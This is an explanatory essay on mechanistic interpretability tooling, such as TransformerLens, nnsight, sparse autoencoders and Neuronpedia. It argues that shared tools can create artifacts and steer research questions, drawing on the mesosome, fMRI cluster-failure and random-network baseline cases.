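# How shared interpretability tools can create artifacts and narrow the questions researchers ask

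## What interpretability researchers measure and which tools they share

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research into how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Developers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, rather than writing the network's internal procedure themselves, so they mostly can't say how the finished network works. Interpretability researchers start from those numbers and work backwards. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) compare this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves taking it apart, guessing what each part does, and then testing the guesses.

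Many interpretability experiments rely on a small set of free programs and public datasets. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls one of these programs, TransformerLens, "a key practical tool" for such experiments. Sharing tools saves researchers a lot of work, but it can also create artifacts and narrow research. An artifact is a result that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis rather than from the network. Research narrows when it drifts towards questions that the available tools make easy to investigate, whatever their importance. Judging how far either may be happening requires some knowledge of what researchers measure and how.

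### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The documentation of nnsight, a library for reading and editing a model's internals, shows a run of GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The eight words become ten tokens because GPT-2's vocabulary has no single token for "Eiffel", and each token gets a vector of 768 numbers. Any number or vector the network computes between input and output is called an activation.

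*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each token as having a running vector, called its residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts.

The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For token $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights depend on how well a learned "query" from token $i$ matches a learned "key" from token $j$, and they sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream of token $i$:

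$$\text{Attn}(X)_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream of token $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies from it.

The second part, the MLP (also called the feedforward block), works on each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}=\sum_u n_u w_u$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the stream into a longer list of numbers, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each of them, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each resulting number $n_u$ is the activation of one neuron. That neuron adds the vector $w_u$, a row of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the stream in proportion to $n_u$. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. This reason doesn't apply to the individual numbers in the residual stream, because if the stream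 were rotated and the rotation undone in the weights that follow, the model would compute the same output from quite different numbers.

A normalization step comes before each block. The classic version, LayerNorm, takes a vector $z$, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. By default, TransformerLens used to fold that last multiplication and shift into the next weight matrix, which doesn't change the output.

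At the end, a matrix $W_U$ converts the last token's stream into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. As the final stream is a sum of everything the heads and neurons added, so are the logits, provided one treats the scale of the final normalization as fixed. A researcher can therefore ask how much one particular head pushed the model towards "Paris". Much of the field's everyday practice rests on this piece of arithmetic.

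### One experiment, from prompt to claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know where in GPT-2 the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris reaches the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

The researcher first needs to choose a prompt carefully. In nnsight's documentation, GPT-2 continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the middle of", which doesn't name the city. Adding "the city of" to the prompt fixes this. Next, the researcher loads the model, which takes one line of code in TransformerLens. A second line runs the prompt and returns the logits and a cache of the activations from that run. TransformerLens collects these activations through hooks, which are points in the model's code where a researcher can read or replace an activation while the model runs.

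The cache alone only supports observations. The researcher might find that a head in a late layer pushed hard towards "Paris", but another component might have done the same job had that head been missing. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a library for a different kind of model, criticizes people in the field for repeatedly measuring a contribution and reporting it as a cause. Researchers test for causes by intervening, and their standard intervention is activation patching.

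It needs a second prompt, say "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs this one and caches it too. Then the Eiffel Tower prompt runs again, except that at layer $\ell$ a hook swaps the last token's residual stream for the one from the Colosseum run, and the remaining layers carry on with the transplanted vector. Let $d$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of the patch is

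$$e_\ell=\frac{d_{\text{Eiffel}}-d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{Eiffel}}-d_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if the model now answers as though it had read about the Colosseum.

Researchers know both ends of the curve in advance, so they learn from its shape in between. Before the first layer, the last token's vector holds little beyond the word "of" and its position, so patching it should do almost nothing. After the last layer, that vector determines the output, so the effect has to be 1. If the effect jumps at layer 9, the researcher may claim that attention heads in layer 9 bring the city to the end of the sentence, and then patch those heads one at a time. After enough of these experiments, the researcher has a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the behavior.

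A claim based on patching depends on many choices. The researcher chooses the pair of prompts, where to patch and what to measure, but someone else, usually a stranger to the researcher, chose how the library loads the model. A different metric, such as the probability of "Paris", can produce a differently shaped curve from the same run.

### From activations to named features

Patching whole layers or heads shows researchers where something happens in a network, but little about what the activations represent. Early work looked for this in individual neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition,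 the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in tiny networks trained to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were usually active together, but stored more, with some interference, when each feature was rarely active. If large models do the same, the right units to study are directions, which researchers have to find, rather than individual neurons. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons in real models are polysemantic.

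A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found. They imagined a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss drops to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so training favors a neuron that fires for two features. They had tried building networks without superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret, so they turned to using a second network to take trained networks apart.

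That second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Let $x$ be an activation vector, written now as a column. The encoder computes

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)$$

and the decoder tries to get $x$ back:

$$\hat{x}=W_d\,f(x)+b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Each entry $f_i(x)$ says how strongly latent $i$ is active, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to it. (People often call a latent a feature once it seems to stand for a concept.) Training minimizes

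$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over a great many activations. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes activity, and the constant $\lambda$, which the researcher picks, sets the exchange rate between them: a higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. The columns of $W_d$ have length one, as otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by making its activations tiny and its directions long. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries, which comes to much the same trade.

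The loss doesn't measure meaning or what the original network does with $x$ afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they could later use those downstream effects as a separate check. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They also deliberately chose a weaker algorithm than others available, an early case of interpretability researchers considering artifacts when choosing a tool. They worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

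A dictionary can contain thousands of unlabeled latents, so researchers use a language model to label them. They give the model the texts on which a latent is most active, with the activations marked, and it writes a short description. To test the description, they give it to a language model along with some other text, without the activations, and the model predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The automated interpretability score is typically the correlation between those predictions and the true values. In a variant that takes less compute, the model only has to identify which of several texts activate the latent, and the score is based on how many it gets right.

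The score depends heavily on which texts are in the test. A latent's strongest activations might all occur on legal contracts, while its weaker and far more numerous ones follow no clear pattern. The description "legal contracts" would then score very well on a test built from the strongest examples. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the launch post of a website for browsing latents, warns that top examples can mislead and recommends trying latents on new text. Even a perfect score would only show that the description predicts when the latent is active, and the network might not use the latent's direction at all.

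### The shared tools

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he was frustrated with the public tools, and he modeled its core on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. TransformerLens made the field accessible to people with a laptop and a free online notebook. Many of them learn with it, because the exercises in ARENA, a popular training course, use it throughout. For its first years, the library rebuilt every model inside one standard implementation, so analysis code written once would run on all of them. But each new architecture took real work to add. Bryce Meyer, then the library's maintainer, wrote on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* page that version 2 covered about 200 models. Jonah Larson, the primary maintainer since February 2026, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that version 3.0 instead leaves a model's original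 code in place and puts hooks around it. The library now loads more than 9,000 models.

The main alternative to TransformerLens is nnsight, which runs the original model instead of a rebuilt version and works on any network written in the standard PyTorch framework. It comes from the group at Northeastern University that runs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how researchers can write experiments on their own machines and have the service run them on models too large for those machines. Until recently, choosing between the libraries involved a trade-off, which Dumas (2025) described in *nnterp*. TransformerLens gave a consistent interface but numbers that didn't quite match the original model, while nnsight gave exact numbers but used different names for the same part in every model. Dumas's package adds standard names on top of nnsight.

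SAELens, which Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain, trains SAEs, loads pretrained ones and works with either access library. A smaller package, dictionary_learning, by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller, also trains SAEs and collects activations through nnsight. Many researchers never need to train an SAE, because whole collections are free to download. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, Alibaba has Qwen Scope, and a team at Fudan University has Llama Scope. The opening example in SAELens's documentation loads a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers, or roughly seven latents per dimension. Anyone who runs that example is using a width, a sparsity setting and a set of training texts that DeepMind chose.

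Researchers can compare dictionaries with *SAEBench*, a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. They built it because most earlier papers measured progress by proxies such as reconstruction error, whose practical relevance was unclear.

Much of this ends up on Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, and funded by Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, among others. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, read the automatic descriptions, and turn a latent up to see how the model's text changes. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models, so neurons are still part of what researchers share. The newest items on the front page aren't SAEs; one is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation directly into plain English.

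Reliable usage figures are scarce, and the best available are download counts. On DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, the *transformer_lens* page listed 19,775 weekly downloads in April 2026, and the *nnsight* page listed 6,807 in March. The *sae-lens* page lists 18,241, but installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, so much of the TransformerLens count may come from SAELens installs. Automated systems also download packages, often many times a day. The counts suggest that TransformerLens still reaches more machines than nnsight, but they support few other conclusions.

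The tools overlap in people as well as software. SAELens and Neuronpedia come from the same organization, and Lin, Bloom, Chanin and Nanda contributed to SAEBench. Such overlap is expected in a small field and is probably one reason the tools fit together so well. But when two of them agree, the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because both can depend on the same code, people and habits.

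### Error, artifact and narrowing

Complaints about tools tend to run together things that need separate treatment.

The plainest case is a coding error, where a program computes something other than what its author intended. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released its own engine for running models, with 34 standard hook points. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports that comparing it with rival engines on more than 50 models revealed several wrong outputs in the rivals. Researchers can find such errors by comparing two programs' outputs, and then fix them.

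A method can produce an artifact even when the code implements it correctly. For example, if the weight $\lambda$ on the sparsity penalty is high enough, an SAE will describe practically any set of vectors with a few active latents each, because the loss penalizes latent activity. A researcher who then reports that the network's activations are sparse is describing an effect of the penalty. The network may well store its information in sparse features, but this observation can't show it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

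Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page notes that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, and that in one test the logits of TransformerLens' version of Mixtral differed from the original's with a standard deviation of about 0.002. There is no bug to fix, but a difference of that kind would be an artifact if a researcher mistook it for a fact about Mixtral.

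Shared tools can narrow the questions researchers ask even if every published result is correct. The high-level functions of TransformerLens were written for models that output a list of logits over a vocabulary. Reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training, output a score instead, so those functions didn't fit, and *reward-lens* exists to fill the gap. TransformerLens can load state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, but its main verification suite doesn't cover them because its checks rely on transformer parts. Neither case proves that anybody dropped a project, since a determined researcher can always write new code, as happened with *reward-lens*. The cases do show that some models take more work to study with the shared tools. No single paper can show whether that extra work has changed what people study, because answering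 that requires looking at the whole body of published work.

People disagree about which effect of shared tools dominates. Some think the tools produce artifacts, which spread because so many researchers use the same tools. Others think most individual findings are sound, but the tools determine which questions researchers ask. A more hopeful view is that sharing is the field's best protection, because a fault in a library that thousands of people use is much easier to find than one in a private script.

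## The view that shared tools produce findings of their own

According to one view of shared tools, scientists are often wrong to trust a result more, as they usually do, when several laboratories report it. Laboratories that run the same procedure repeat any error it contains, so they will agree whether or not the thing they report exists.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose a method reports a structure that isn't there 5% of the time. If five laboratories make such mistakes independently, the chance that all five do so is $0.05^5$, or about three in ten million. Now suppose there is also a probability $q$ that the method has a built-in flaw that produces the structure every time. Then

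$$P(\text{all five report it}\mid\text{it isn't there})=q+(1-q)\times 0.05^5$$

which can't fall below $q$ however many laboratories join in. If $q$ is 10%, five agreeing laboratories are barely more convincing than two. To bring $q$ down, somebody has to examine the method itself or use another method that doesn't share the flaw.

Several sciences have had this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* points out that biologists have often replicated data perfectly and later found them unreliable. Its main example is the mesosome.

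### Mesosomes

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier looked at very thin slices of bacteria in an electron microscope and saw folds of membrane inside the cells. Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. Nobody could check them with a light microscope, because bacteria are too small. The electron microscope works only in a vacuum, so biologists had to fix the cells chemically, mostly with osmium tetroxide, then embed them in resin and slice them. A refined fixation recipe from 1958 made the pictures reproducible, which probably helped convince biologists that mesosomes were real.

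Biologists soon proposed functions for mesosomes. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls that Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where he worked, took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. Others thought they helped build the cell wall. In many pictures they touched the bacterium's DNA, so Antoinette Ryter and colleagues proposed that mesosomes attach the DNA to the cell membrane and then divide in two, which lets the copied DNA separate. *E. coli* has no mesosomes of this kind, but its DNA presumably attached to the membrane directly, so the model could still fit.

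Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *Bacillus subtilis* with freeze-fracture, which involves freezing living cells, cracking them open in a vacuum and making a metal replica of the broken surface. The technique needs no chemical fixation, and frozen yeast cells could resume growth after thawing. Nanninga eventually concluded that cells prepared this way showed no mesosomes. Mesosomes did appear when he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

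The second half of that experiment makes it persuasive. If he had frozen only unfixed cells, a critic could have replied that freeze-fracture can't show mesosomes. But it did show them in fixed cells, which pointed to fixation as the cause.

Nanninga published these results between 1969 and 1973. He remembers that they met with "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility" at conferences, and he softened the last sentence of his 1971 paper to a recommendation of "some care". Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues settled the matter in 1983, thirty years after the first sighting of mesosomes and fourteen after Nanninga first published his doubts. For *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, they cut thin sections from frozen cells that they had neither fixed nor stained, and confirmed that mesosomes are artifacts that appear in large numbers during osmium fixation. Until then, they wrote,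 biologists had quite often considered mesosomes essential organelles.

Historians and philosophers disagree about how biologists came to reject the mesosome. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the case refutes robustness, a popular rule for telling real things from artifacts by trusting results on which different methods agree. As Culp (1994) summarizes his argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists prepared bacteria with a variety of techniques for 15 years and took the pictures as evidence for mesosomes, then concluded that those same techniques had produced the mesosomes. Culp replied that a fuller reading of the literature supports the rule, and that microscopists rejected mesosomes because the more robust body of data ended up against them.

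Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubted that robustness had much to do with how microscopists judged mesosomes. On his account they used "reliable process reasoning", trusting data as long as they had reason to trust the process that produced them. They gave up mesosomes when experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes. Rasmussen answered the critics in 2001, and Hudson (2003) replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*.

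Hudson's account seems to fit the freezing experiment better. Nanninga added and removed one step of a procedure and watched the mesosomes appear and disappear, rather than counting how many methods were on each side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a difficulty with Culp's version. When methods conflict, her rule requires a way to tell which side's data are more robust, and nobody has produced one. Still, Rasmussen's history should worry anyone who relies on shared tools, because varied techniques offer little protection if they share the faulty step. If an interpretability researcher runs one sparse autoencoder through two access libraries, the comparison checks the libraries, but both results share any fault in the autoencoder.

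Chemical fixation still deforms membranes, and biologists now know to check for this deformation. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures*, a recent study of stacked membranes, compared samples prepared by chemical fixation with samples prepared by high-pressure freezing. Convoluted membranes appeared only in the chemically fixed samples.

### A dead salmon and three software packages

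Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test whether each voxel responded to a task. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses this result as a warning for interpretability research.

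The salmon's apparent activity came from the number of tests. An fMRI analysis may run more than 100,000 tests, one per voxel, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Early studies often called a voxel active if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong from noise alone, was below .001. With 100,000 tests, about 100 voxels will pass that cutoff even if none are active. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, the cutoff for each voxel must be $0.05/100{,}000$, or one in two million.

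A result from one fish can't show how often published studies went wrong. Methods of correction already existed in 2009, but many researchers didn't use them. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

Even when researchers did correct for multiple comparisons, the correction itself could be wrong, which was harder to notice. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested the corrections in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common fMRI packages. Most researchers who correct apply the correction to clusters of neighboring voxels. The software first keeps every voxel that passes a fairly lenient cutoff, such as p = .01, and joins neighboring ones into clusters. It then reports only clusters too large to plausibly be noise.

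The packages decided how large a cluster must be to count as brain activity by assuming that the similarity between voxels in noise falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the noise is equally smooth all over the brain. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, explain that real scans violate both assumptions. The similarity extends much further than the bell curve predicts, and the smoothness varies from place to place. Noise therefore forms large clusters more often than these assumptions predict, and the packages report the noise as brain activity.

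To measure the false positive rate, the team needed scans with no response to a task. They took public scans of healthy people resting in the scanner, made up the timing of a task that nobody had performed, and put random groups of these people through the standard analysis. Any cluster the software reported was therefore a false positive. They ran 3 million of these analyses, and if the correction worked, 5% should have reported at least one cluster. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols gives the rate at the .01 cutoff as 50% or more, and the paper's significance statement put the worst cases at 70%. The rate was much lower at the stricter cutoff of .001, but still almost always above 5%.

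The team also tried a permutation test, which shuffles people between the groups many times and records how large the clusters get. The test estimates the size of noise clusters from the data, so it needs neither assumption. It gave the right error rate when comparing two groups, but sometimes failed when testing a single group. In their follow-up, Eklund and colleagues blamed those failures on artifacts from physiological noise in the test data itself, especially in scans from Oulu in Finland. After they cleaned the scans and used two-sided tests, the permutation test gave an error rate of about 5% on every dataset, while FSL's standard test still gave too many false positives.

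One critic, Scott Slotnick, argued that resting scans can't stand in for data without a signal. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, answered that resting activity is also present during tasks, where it counts as noise, and that a method ought to cope with it. They had also taken a similar group of people who all performed a task, split them at random into two groups, and found the same rates of false positives, which are hard to attribute to the use of resting scans. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) raised a different objection in a commentary, pointing out that the outcome depends heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, which the team had left at its default of 2 millimeters.

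*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, another reply, objects that the method fails only with a low cutoff, and that this was well known. If so, the fault is narrower than the headlines suggested. But critics of shared tools worry about pretty much this situation, where specialists know about a fault while other people keep publishing with the method.

The choice of package also seems to have influenced which researchers ran into the fault. Nichols posted counts from 480 studies that had reported their cutoff. The cutoff was .01 or looser in 53 of the 68 studies that used FSL, but in only 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Many researchers had probably kept the default, which was .001 in SPM and close to .01 in FSL.

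While testing the packages, the team also found an ordinary bug in AFNI's tool for judging cluster sizes. For 15 years, the tool had reported p-values that were too low, until its developers fixed it in May 2015. A post from the Stanford Center for Reproducible Neuroscience complains that a growing number of papers did most of their analysis in FSL or SPM and then switched to the AFNI tool for the correction. Its author thought the bug explained why. A tool that overstates significance in this way will attract users even if none of them intends to cheat.

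Then there is the question of how many papers all this affected. The Register (2016) quoted the paper's original claim that the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies" and compared it to making a bonfire of thousands of papers. But 40,000 was roughly the size of the entire fMRI literature. Nichols regretted the number and worked out a better one:

$$40{,}000\times 0.80\times 0.59\times 0.79\times 0.24\approx 3{,}600$$

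The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that correct for multiple tests, the share of those that use clusters, and the share of those with a cutoff of .01 or looser. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying that it changed the interpretation and not a fact, but then agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies". In 2018 the team estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 studies had used the worst cutoff.

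Even those papers aren't necessarily wrong. A false-positive rate of 50% means that a test has a 50% chance of finding an effect when none exists, not that half of the published findings are false. Nichols wrote that a strong effect would survive a better test. He also worried about a larger group, the roughly 13,000 papers that had used no correction at all. The most widespread problem in fMRI may therefore have been that researchers skipped a safeguard their software already offered.

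### Five structures from one program

Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, announced in December 2006 that his group was retracting five papers on the structures of proteins in cell membranes. The earliest had appeared in 2001, and the same program had caused errors in all five.

Crystallographers work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. They get some of the information they need from small differences between paired measurements. Chang's program swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. The group therefore got a mirror image of the correct map and fitted the protein's chain to it. The maps were too coarse for the mistake to be obvious. In 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a related protein that didn't match the group's, which exposed the mistake.

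Three of the five papers described the same protein from different bacteria. All three depended on the same few lines of code, so they did not independently confirm one another, though they could appear to. This supports the argument about repeated errors, but it is weaker evidence against shared tools because the program was the group's own and not part of a standard package. If other laboratories had used it, they might have published more inverted structures, or one of them might have noticed the swap before 2006.

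### Random networks as test subjects

Machine-learning researchers can run their own version of the dead salmon experiment. They replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and run the usual analysis. The random network is a null model, a system known to lack the structure they are looking for. If the analysis finds the structure anyway, the finding can't be due to anything the network learned.

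In *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led the classifier to its answer. They randomized a trained classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps each time. With some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed, although the network could no longer recognize anything. These maps mostly traced edges in the picture. People had judged them by eye, and an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird". The test showed that looking sensible was no evidence that a map was right. It didn't discredit saliency maps in general, because other methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel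 changed slightly.

Méloux and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They took BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, gave it random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. For each sentence they averaged the activations over all tokens, and they looked for signs that the network distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. They found such signs in two ways, which need different remedies.

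First, they broke each layer's activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and checked whether each one correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several did, with p-values below .05. As in the salmon study, they ran many tests, and about one in twenty will pass by chance. They deliberately left out any correction for this, to show what a careless analysis finds. With a standard correction such as Bonferroni, these correlations are no longer significant.

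Second, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a sentence's sentiment from a layer's activations. It did better than chance on sentences left out of its training. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove this result, because the probe really can predict sentiment from a random network's activations, probably because the words themselves carry the information. A review with "awful" in it gives the network different input from one with "wonderful", and random layers scramble the difference without erasing it. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network had computed the sentiment.

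For that they propose a different comparison. Train the same probe on $B$ random copies of the network, and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T_b$ is the probe's accuracy on random copy $b$. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about .01. The test used 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers came closer. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have reported a strong result at every layer, and so would everyone who repeated the experiment.

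Probes can find more than artifacts. When the team probed BERT for parts of speech, the middle layers still beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat simple guessing. The team also probed Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. For comparison, they randomized the layers but kept the trained token vectors, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer but rose slightly through the trained layers, and the gap in the final layers was far too large to be chance. Pythia's layers had learned something about geography, but a good part of what the probe found was already in the token vectors.

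Other researchers have reported similar artifacts with newer tools, including sparse autoencoders that find seemingly interpretable latents in random transformers. Méloux and colleagues regard random baselines as a low bar, since several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well. But some of these baselines need only a single run of the model or less, and 20 random copies are enough to get a p-value below .05.

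## The view that shared tools decide which questions get asked

Some critics of shared tools worry mostly about the questions that nobody asks, because a popular library makes some questions easy to answer and leaves others as hard as before. Random baselines can expose a false finding, but they don't help with this problem.

A made-up example shows how this can distort a field without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a graduate student can choose between two questions. Answering A is worth 3 units and takes 12 months, or 0.25 units a month. Answering B is worth 1 unit and takes 8 months, or 0.125 units a month, so the student picks A. Then someone releases a library that cuts the work on B to 2 months. B now yields 0.5 units a month, so the student and everyone else in the same position switch to B. At first this is good, because a student can answer six questions like B in the time A would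 take. But the sixth answer usually teaches people less than the first, and if researchers still get as much credit for it, they have no reason to go back to A.

Three older accounts of other sciences describe how tools steer research. They attribute this to scientists' training, their theories and the way laboratories organize work.

### The law of the instrument

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). The blog post *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011) reprints the passage. A small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding, and Kaplan thought scientists likewise frame problems so that solving them takes the techniques they are good at. His example was selecting candidates for pilot training. One psychologist would interview them at length, another would give them projective tests, and a third would run statistics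 on questionnaires.

Kaplan blamed training, which he thought always brings some "trained incapacity". The better people know one way of doing something, the harder they find it to learn another, much as adults keep an accent in a foreign language because they know their own so well.

If Kaplan's law holds in interpretability, researchers' training should predict how they frame a problem. When studying a model that flatters its users, someone who learned on patching exercises would look for the attention heads responsible. Someone who works with SAEs would look for a flattery latent, and a linguist might ask which wordings trigger the flattery.

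Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports a difference of roughly this kind between two communities that study language models with similar methods. Members of the older one, which grew out of natural language processing (NLP), like to analyze models with linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. Those topics were still niche, though growing, in the newer mechanistic interpretability community, which drew many people from outside NLP. This is weak evidence for Kaplan's law, since people also choose their training based on the questions they already like.

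### Statistics as a model of the mind

Gigerenzer's *From Tools to Theories* (1991) described a deeper effect, in which scientists start by using a tool to test their theories and end up building the tool into the theories. He claimed that tools suggest new theoretical concepts once scientists use them routinely, and that colleagues accept those concepts more readily if they know the tool themselves.

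One of his cases is the detection of faint sounds. For over a century, psychologists had assumed that a person hears a tone when its effect on the nervous system passes a fixed threshold. Around 1955, W. P. Tanner and others replaced the threshold with a statistical test that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had devised for choosing between two hypotheses. On the new theory, the listener's mind receives some sensory input $x$ and reports a tone if

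$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{tone and noise})}{P(x\mid\text{noise alone})}>c$$

The listener sets the criterion $c$ by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss. Psychologists could now ask what makes people shift $c$. They also began to record false alarms and misses as separate kinds of error, which Gigerenzer thinks was uncommon before. No new data had prompted the theory, and Tanner and John Swets admitted in 1954 that it seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data.

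Harold Kelley's 1967 theory of how people explain everyday events followed the same pattern. Kelley proposed that people find causes by unconsciously performing an analysis of variance, a statistical method that about 70% of experimental psychology articles used by then. The method needs repeated observations, so researchers started telling their subjects how often things happened. Frequencies had played no role in Albert Michotte's earlier studies of when people see one moving dot as pushing another. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking, but psychologists who followed Kelley concentrated on the one kind that the method handles.

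Gigerenzer also looked at what happened before experimental psychologists adopted these statistics. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a model that was mathematically equivalent to Tanner's, but he never thought of it as a mind weighing two kinds of error. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik described the mind as an "intuitive statistician", but most colleagues rejected the idea. Brunswik's statistician calculated correlations, the tool of a rival branch of psychology. Both cases fit the theory, but Gigerenzer knew of only one of each kind.

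On this account, interpretability researchers will come to use "feature" to mean whatever an SAE returns. One way to check is whether they can still say that a model has a feature the SAE missed, since that statement makes no sense if a feature is an SAE latent by definition.

Recent descriptions of SAEs differ. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) says they decompose activations into "monosemantic features", as if every SAE achieved its designers' goal. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously presents SAEs as a method for recovering "candidate feature coordinates" and recommends causal tests of any proposed mechanism.

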